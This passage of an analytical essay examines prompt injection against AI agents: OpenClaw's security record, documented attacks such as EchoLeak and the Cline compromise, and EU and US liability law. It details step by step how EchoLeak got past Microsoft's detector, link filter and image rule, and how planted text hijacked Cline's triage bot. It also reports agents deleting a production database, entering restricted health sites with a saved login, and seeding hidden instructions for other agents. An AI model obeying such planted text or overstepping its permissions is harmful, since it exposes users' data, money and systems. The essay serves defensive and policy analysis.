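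The study had only 40 test tasks, so the gap between 47.5% and 27.5% is eight tasks. Zorz (2026) adds in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already worked. The comparison is also between two trained models, so it doesn't show that training on more attacks is worse than not training at all.

Defenders of wide release expect companies to learn from the many attacks that millions of users attract. But criminals copy whatever works, so a company might collect thousands of versions of one trick. Majumdar and Chavan's model of repeated repair supports this concern, because the most important factor in it is how many attacks each repair stops. Training can also make an agent less useful. The second small model, Llama-8B, completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training on the two collections and between 15% and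 30% afterwards.

### OpenClaw after its release

Steinberger predicted that OpenClaw's popularity would lead more people to work on prompt injection. It did lead more people to look for bugs. When the project was five months old, Steinberger reported in the talk *State of the Claw* that it had received 1,142 security advisories, or almost 17 a day. The project had closed about 60% of them, and the people who submitted them had marked 99 as critical.

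Few of the reports came with useful repairs. Many seemed to come from AI agents, but volunteers still had to read them carefully. Steinberger argued that some of the alarming ones applied only to configurations that almost nobody used. Engineers from Nvidia and other companies helped the volunteers review reports and strengthen the code. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the project, since it publishes a guide to running OpenClaw on its hardware. So demand for the product brought in paid security work, as the incentive premise predicts.

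Much of this work made it harder for a tricked model to do damage. For example, OpenClaw had a list of settings the model was not allowed to change, but developers added new settings without adding them to the list. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, a tricked model could have changed how OpenClaw ran commands or forwarded credentials. Protecting those settings is worthwhile, but it doesn't make the model harder to trick.

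OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counts 933 contributors and more than 16,000 sets of changes. Some of the security improvements clearly reflect experience with users. People had put OpenClaw's control page on the public internet, and the new installer blocks network installations that would expose the page without a login, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. When users enter passwords and keys, OpenClaw now also hides them from the model.

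But OpenClaw's sandbox is still off by default, according to TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026). By default, OpenClaw also runs commands on the user's computer without asking, which its developers call "intentional UX" (user experience). They close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a permission rule, a login or the sandbox. This is a reasonable way to sort reports when nobody can patch the underlying flaw, but it means we can learn little about prompt injection from the number of closed advisories.

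According to OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing*, an agent in the sandbox has no network access and can't see the user's workspace unless the user allows it. These limits would interfere with many tasks, which is probably why the sandbox is off by default. OpenClaw also has an intermediate setting that sandboxes every session except the user's main one, and Steinberger recommends a sandbox for any agent in a group chat. As with the firewall in Windows XP, most users will probably never turn the sandbox on.

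In February 2026, the researcher Shea-Blymyer told Goldman (2026) that OpenClaw could reveal a lot about new security problems before companies tried such agents. He also thought average users might want to avoid it unless they wished to become "the subject of security research". Together, these points are a good argument for releasing an agent to willing experts, but OpenClaw was open to everyone.

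### How much did release cause?

Releasing agents probably led to most of the work on their settings and permissions. OpenClaw's installer check responds to a mistake its users made, and Anthropic introduced auto mode as a safer choice for people who were skipping permission requests altogether. Developers evidently acted after seeing how customers behaved, though they could have foreseen some of this from the history of macros.

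The improvement in the models owes more to research. In 2024, a year before it released Atlas, OpenAI was already working on making its automated attacks less repetitive. Academic researchers also learn a great deal by experimenting on models, without releasing a product or putting customers' email accounts at risk. In 2026, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models identify who is speaking partly by the style of the text. When they rewrote hostile text to sound less like a model's own reasoning, the average success rate of their attacks fell from 61% to 10%.

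It is harder to say how much releasing agents helped fund security research. Training GPT-Red was expensive, and OpenAI could afford it partly because it was already selling products. But a company with a profitable chatbot could have paid for the same research while limiting its agents to a pilot. Competition makes this less likely in practice, since rivals would have been selling agents in the meantime.

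The uptake premise is closer to true for agents than it was for most of the older software, because only a few companies run the most widely used agents and can change them for all users at once. For example, Anthropic closed Paul's loophole without asking customers to install anything.

OpenClaw users have to update their own copies. The project released a new version about every two days, then went nearly seven weeks without one before version 2.0. Users complained that the program sometimes failed to start after an update, which gives them a reason to delay the next one.

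A company that controls its software centrally still can't deliver a fix that nobody has invented. Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy those instructions into new documents. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before the attack became public, but Willison found that it still had no mitigation for the whole class of attack. Central control also spreads mistakes, since a weakness in auto mode's judgement affects everyone who relies on the default.

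### When nothing goes wrong

Use could make developers and customers less careful, rather than more careful as the shipping argument assumes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance* in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. Engineers had found damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. Because those flights had returned safely, NASA gradually came to accept the damage, until a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

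Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in 2025. He argued that companies let unreliable models take important actions, see that it usually goes well, and then drop human oversight. They mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security. Willison shared the worry and predicted that a disaster of this kind, involving programming agents, would happen in 2026. In August 2026, he still hoped to be proved wrong by the end of the year.

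A year without a successful attack can be weak evidence that an agent is secure, because it may mainly reflect how few people were attacking. Suppose an office agent reads 50,000 emails a year, and one email in 100,000 contains an attack that would work. The chance of no successful attack in the first year is about 61%. The office might then let the agent make payments, which gives criminals more reason to attack it. If they send ten times as many attacks that would work, the chance of a second year without a successful attack is less than 1%.

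Relaxing human oversight is not always deviance. If people approve 86% of clearly dangerous commands, replacing their approval with a better automatic check makes an agent safer for any given task. The danger is that people respond by leaving the agent alone for longer or giving it access to more, which none of the published tests measure.

Customers may also come to depend on broad permissions, as advertisers came to depend on third-party cookies. A business that has built its procedures around an agent with access to every file and account will resist a default that removes some of that access. OpenClaw's users may not depend on broad permissions yet. TechSpot found that those who remain mostly give it narrow jobs, such as watching an inbox for important messages or comparing flights. These jobs don't need unrestricted use of a computer, so a stricter default would probably break much less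 now than in a few years.

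## Attacks on agents so far, and who pays for them

Most publicly known attacks on AI agents are demonstrations by security researchers, and few have documented victims. The lack of documented victims helps the case for releasing agents early, which depends on harm staying limited while developers look for a repair. But it also means that visible losses have so far done little to make developers spend more on a repair.

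Most incidents in which agents have done real damage involved no attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Agents did real-world harm in 72 of them, and only ten of those involved an attacker. In the other 62, the agent was doing its assigned task but missed an ordinary hazard. For example, Replit's programming agent deleted a company's production database in July 2025, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission.

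These figures come from public reports, so they leave out any company whose agent leaked its email without anyone noticing. The table lists five of the better-known attempts to manipulate an agent.

| Case | What happened | Known effect outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Researchers emailed hidden instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot | None |
| Cline, early 2026 | An attacker put instructions in the title of a problem report | Developers' computers installed unwanted software |
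| Meta's support bot, reported June 2026 | Hackers asked the bot to link new email addresses to other people's accounts | Hackers took over Instagram accounts |
| Invoice fraud, October 2026 | Criminals hid text for AI agents in emails with false invoices | Real companies received them, losses unknown |
| Alibaba Cloud, December 2026 | The company sent visiting agents prompts that asked for local data | Unknown |

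Willison thinks the Meta case hardly counts as prompt injection, since the hackers just asked for the accounts. It is closer to Hardy's confused deputy problem, because the bot used its own authority on behalf of people who had none.

### EchoLeak, an attack without a click

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. In 2025, the company Aim Security showed that an outsider could steal data through it knowing only the employee's email address. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes the steps:

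1. The attacker sends the employee an email containing instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something confidential, and Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with the relevant files.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer. The image's web address contains the confidential data.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the data in it, to the attacker.

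Microsoft had three defences against this. A detector looked for prompt injection, a filter removed outside links, and a browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites. The researchers got past the detector by wording the email as if it were meant for a human reader. They then wrote the link in a format the filter missed and sent the request through a Microsoft Teams address that the browser rule allowed.

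Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

That is reassuring, but attacks like this can be hard to detect. The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's research agent send private data to an attacker. The attack worked every time in repeated tests. The data was sent from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of the attack in its own logs.

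### Cline, an agent that installed another agent

Cline makes a programming agent. In December 2025, its developers set up Anthropic's Claude to sort the problem reports that anyone can post on the project's GitHub page. Claude could run commands, and its prompt included the title of each report, so a stranger could give it instructions by writing them in a title.

The researcher Adnan Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not answer that report or three later messages. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the attack that followed. Khan had tested the attack on a public copy of Cline's code, where somebody else apparently found it. On 27 January, that person posted a report and used its title to tell Claude to install a "helper" before continuing. Installing the helper ran the attacker's code.

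The keys for publishing new versions of Cline were in a separate system from Claude's sorting system, but the two shared a store of temporary files. The attacker could plant a file there and steal the keys when the publishing system used it.

Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable system within about 30 minutes. Cline then tried to cancel the stolen keys but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the remaining key to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. That version was available for about eight hours, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads.

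Cline says the release delivered no malicious code, and Bargury thinks it was probably a bug hunter's demonstration. The people who installed it were still victims, because someone had put an agent with broad powers on their computers without asking.

Both Schneier and Culp could cite this case in their dispute about disclosure. More than five weeks of private messages achieved nothing, and Cline made a repair within half an hour of publication. But the attacker seems to have copied the technique from Khan's public test. The repair removed only Cline's own exposure and did not make Claude any harder to trick.

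### Two cases from late 2026

On 22 October 2026, the company Sublime Security observed emails that combined ordinary invoice fraud with prompt injection. In *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, Trent (2026) describes invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company. The senders posed as chief executives or founders of the targeted companies, included fake earlier messages, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. Most recipients were financial controllers.

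The emails also contained an instruction for AI agents, in white one-pixel text made of characters that don't normally appear on screen. It isn't clear whether any agent obeyed it or any company paid. The hidden text took the criminals almost no effort to add, and if it failed, the fraud could still work on a human reader.

The best documented harmful case of late 2026 involved no attacker. In September, Australia began investigating how an OpenAI agent got into several government health websites, including one for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Wang and colleagues recreated the incident offline to test the reported cause. Agents built on five current models used the browser's saved login to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 trials with that cause present, and in none of the 30 trials without it.

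Across all the rebuilt incidents, the five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of trials. For every model, the incidents without an attacker caused more harm than those with prompt injection. A filter that looks for planted instructions can't prevent these accidents, because they don't involve any. None of the models caused harm when the user had to confirm actions or when software tracked where data went. The trials don't show whether people would keep reading the confirmation requests.

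### How common is planted text?

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive. They found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. About 80% of the instructions came from the sites' own operators. The most common kind was a command for an AI model to return random numbers. Others were meant to protect content, expose automated visitors or improve a company's reputation.

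The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing such text. Some smaller models followed its instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was intact. These rates are a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed, because that attacker would test the text first.

People often quote a larger figure from the same study, about 15,300 planted instructions. That count includes results from two other search services that the researchers queried specifically for such instructions, so it doesn't show how common they are on the web.

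Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) repeats that figure and adds that detections of long malicious texts rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, approaching 1% of everything observed in May. Detections of short ones stayed about the same. Check Point thinks the rise is consistent with more indirect prompt injection, since agents read long documents. But the detections are attempts flagged by Check Point's own products, not successful attacks, and the rise could partly reflect changes in what customers use agents for.

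Google scanned several versions of the same web archive and found mostly pranks and attempts to promote businesses. Malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but they were crude. The archive leaves out most social media, and neither scan could cover private email. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint found no sophisticated campaign either, although it saw the same wording on several domains and suspected organised tools. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that by July another company, Zscaler, had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

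Legitimate companies also plant instructions. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud asked agents for local data and their operating instructions as a measure against abuse, and agreed to stop after this became public. Check Point Research cites a Microsoft finding that 31 companies hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" links. Clicking one could make a user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source.

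None of this gives a figure for losses. A victim may not know that an agent was involved, and a company that does know may prefer not to say. A payment that an agent makes after reading a false invoice may look like any other invoice fraud in a bank's records.

### Which harms can someone undo?

A company can restore a deleted file if it has a backup, and a bank can sometimes recall a payment if the customer reports it quickly. Cryptocurrency payments are usually impossible to reverse, and nobody can make a stolen medical record private again. Stolen passwords and keys are in between because their owners can cancel them, though Cline's experience shows how easily this can go wrong.

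Some attacks also persist or spread. Check Point Research used ordinary chat messages to gradually fill an OpenClaw agent's memory with false notes, until the agent ran a harmful command it had earlier refused. Måløy hid instructions in a Word document that could make Copilot copy them into new documents. Outside the laboratory, a self-copying program called GlassWorm has reached more than 150 code repositories by hiding in add-on tools for AI agents. GlassWorm relies on malicious code and doesn't need to trick a model, but it shows how quickly a compromise could spread among developers who share tools.

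AI agents may also become the attackers. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing how well models could hack with their safety filters off and with internet access. One model mistook a real software project for part of the test. It posted a problem report containing a hidden instruction for other programming agents, and used a second account to vouch for its malicious code. The institute found no real-world harm, according to Willison. A similar agent working for a criminal could try this on thousands of projects.

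The record so far doesn't show how large losses could get. Suppose attacks on agents normally cost $10 million a year, but each year there is a 2% chance of a disaster that costs $10 billion. The average annual loss would be about $210 million, yet there would be a 94% chance of no disaster in the first three years. If none occurred, anyone who estimated the average annual loss from those years would underestimate it by a factor of 21.

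Cline was similarly lucky. Bargury found that the attack also exposed the keys used to publish Cline's code-editor extensions, which had millions of installations. Cline cancelled those keys on 9 February, nearly two weeks after the attack began. The harm stayed small mostly because whoever had the keys did no more than install OpenClaw on a few thousand computers. The Concept virus of 1995 also did less harm than it could have, and Melissa followed less than four years later.

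The loss premise is therefore reasonable for an agent with narrow permissions and reversible actions, because its owner can work out the maximum loss in advance. It is much weaker for agents that can publish software, read whole mailboxes or pass instructions to each other.

### What customers agree to

Vendors' contracts leave most of the loss with the customer. OpenAI's standard terms for users outside Europe that took effect in December 2024 offered its services "as is". They limited OpenAI's total liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If an agent sent $20,000 to a criminal, a customer paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 under these terms, about 1% of the loss. Courts don't always enforce such limits, and large companies can negotiate better ones.

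OpenClaw's open-source licence offers users even less, since it disclaims all liability. A stranger whose data an agent leaks hasn't agreed to any of these terms, but would have to find out which agent leaked it and prove that somebody was at fault.

Businesses that use agents remain responsible to their own customers. The chief executive of Deliverance AI, which sells an agent platform, says that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" and that banks stay accountable when their agents fail (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). A bank can demand a safer product or refuse to buy, which probably gives vendors a stronger incentive to make agents safer than complaints from individual subscribers do.

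### How vendors answer reports

Vendors often act quickly when a researcher shows them a specific route for stealing data. The email company Superhuman, for example, treated one such report as a high-priority incident and closed the route. Vendors are less willing to accept responsibility when the agent appears to be working normally.

In Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, Claude refused to run a program that came with a downloaded archive, then wrote its own program, which loaded a hostile file from the archive. Anthropic told Rehberger that this was intended behaviour, according to Constantin (2026) in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*.

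Willison first described this as prompt injection, but later accepted a reader's objection and called it a "confused environment" attack. The correction is right, but it makes little difference to someone whose computer is running an attacker's code. Classification still affects who bears the harm, because a vendor that calls something intended behaviour has less reason to pay a bounty, warn its customers or release a patch.

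### What insurers cover

Insurers disagree about whether to cover AI. In 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition added wording that expressly covers security failures caused by AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which mainly cover injury, property damage and some harms from advertising.

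Fraudulent payments are harder to classify. Many crime insurance policies pay much less when a thief tricks an employee into paying than when a thief breaks into a computer. An agent that pays a false invoice doesn't fit neatly into either category. A company that relies on agents should ask its insurer how it would treat such a payment before it has a loss.

Insurers could eventually improve security by charging more to insure an agent with unlimited access to a bank account than one that can spend at most $50. To set such prices well, they need records of past losses, and few exist yet.

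### Does European law forbid a known, unsolved flaw?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. From 11 December 2027, when its main rules start to apply, products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

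Read literally, this requirement could keep almost every general-purpose agent off the market. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use in practice, and prompt injection often qualifies. But the Act applies the requirement "where applicable" and on the basis of the maker's own risk assessment. A vendor could argue that it covers specific vulnerabilities, such as the route EchoLeak used, and not a general weakness of language models. No court has settled this, since the rule isn't yet in force.

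Regulators will probably prefer the narrower reading, because the broader one would ban useful products that have good safeguards. Even under the narrower reading, the Act requires secure default settings and designs that limit the damage from an attack, and these requirements suit prompt injection better. A regulator could object to an agent that runs commands without a sandbox by default, even if nobody knows how to fix the model. The Act covers installed programs and the remote services they depend on, but it may not cover an agent that exists only as a website.

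One part of the Act has applied since 11 September 2026. Makers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The reports go to authorities, not directly to the public, but they could eventually show how often criminals succeed.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect through national laws, expressly treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless, and the maker can't use its terms of service to avoid liability.

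Under the Directive, a maker can normally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this won't help a company that announced the flaw at launch. The maker remains liable even if a criminal's attack contributed to the damage.

But the Directive covers only some kinds of damage. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property and the loss of data they don't use professionally, but companies can't claim at all. It also excludes purely financial losses and violations of privacy, which are two of the most likely harms from prompt injection. Someone whose family photographs were destroyed by a hijacked agent might have a case, but they would have to rely on other laws if it emptied their bank account or published their email.

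### American guidance

The United States has no general equivalent. CISA and the FBI advise software makers not to release products with certain known weaknesses, but companies don't have to comply. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making software companies liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, but the proposal did not become law during Biden's term. Victims can still sue under ordinary contract and negligence law, and regulators can act against companies that mislead customers about security.

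American consumers have better protection, because a bank usually has to refund an electronic transfer that the customer didn't authorise. This rule resembles the one that Anderson credits with making American banks more careful. However, a transfer may not count as unauthorised if the customer had given account access to the person who made it. It is unsettled how this applies when a criminal tricks an AI agent that the customer has connected to the account.

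### The case against strict liability

A broader law that made vendors pay for all harm from prompt injection, including stolen money, would give them a strong reason to limit what their agents can do. But it couldn't make them fix a flaw that nobody knows how to fix, and some would respond by withdrawing products that do more good than harm.

It would also be hard to decide which vendor should pay. If an attacker tricks an OpenClaw agent into sending out private files, the cause might be the model, OpenClaw's default settings or the user's decision to turn off a safeguard. If vendors had to refund every loss, users would have less reason to keep the safeguards on. For example, a company might remove a $500 payment limit that slowed down its accounts department, knowing the vendor would pay for any fraud.

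Unlimited claims would hurt open-source developers most. Someone who gives away a program earns nothing from it, can't control how others use it and may not be able to afford insurance. Many volunteers, including people who review and repair code, would stop publishing it. Large companies could pay the claims and might face less competition.

The two European laws address this by exempting free software that people develop and supply outside a business. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still responsible for that product. This seems a sensible compromise, although someone who installs a free agent directly may have nobody to claim compensation from.

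A more limited rule could make commercial vendors pay when they leave out safeguards that are already available. For example, the vendor of a bookkeeping agent would have to refund a fraudulent payment if the agent had no list of approved suppliers by default, but not if the customer had removed the list after a clear warning. Vendors could avoid liability without solving prompt injection, and they would have a reason to adopt the measures that work now. The rule would need regular updating, since safeguards that were once reasonable may be useless against new attacks.

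### Incentives without many victims

OpenAI and Anthropic have spent heavily on defences against prompt injection, though few customers are known to have lost anything to it, so past losses are unlikely to explain most of the spending. Researchers' demonstrations and the prospect of selling agents to cautious companies are more plausible reasons. The incentive premise seems to be right about demand for these vendors, but its claim about visible harm has hardly been tested.

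Demand gives vendors a reason to protect paying customers, especially large ones that can leave. It gives them much less reason to protect strangers whose data an agent leaks, and it barely affects a free project whose users accept the risk. The law doesn't yet make up for these weak incentives. Europe's new rules will make neglect more expensive, but they mostly reward safer defaults and faster patches, which vendors already know how to provide. They add little reason to search for a general fix.
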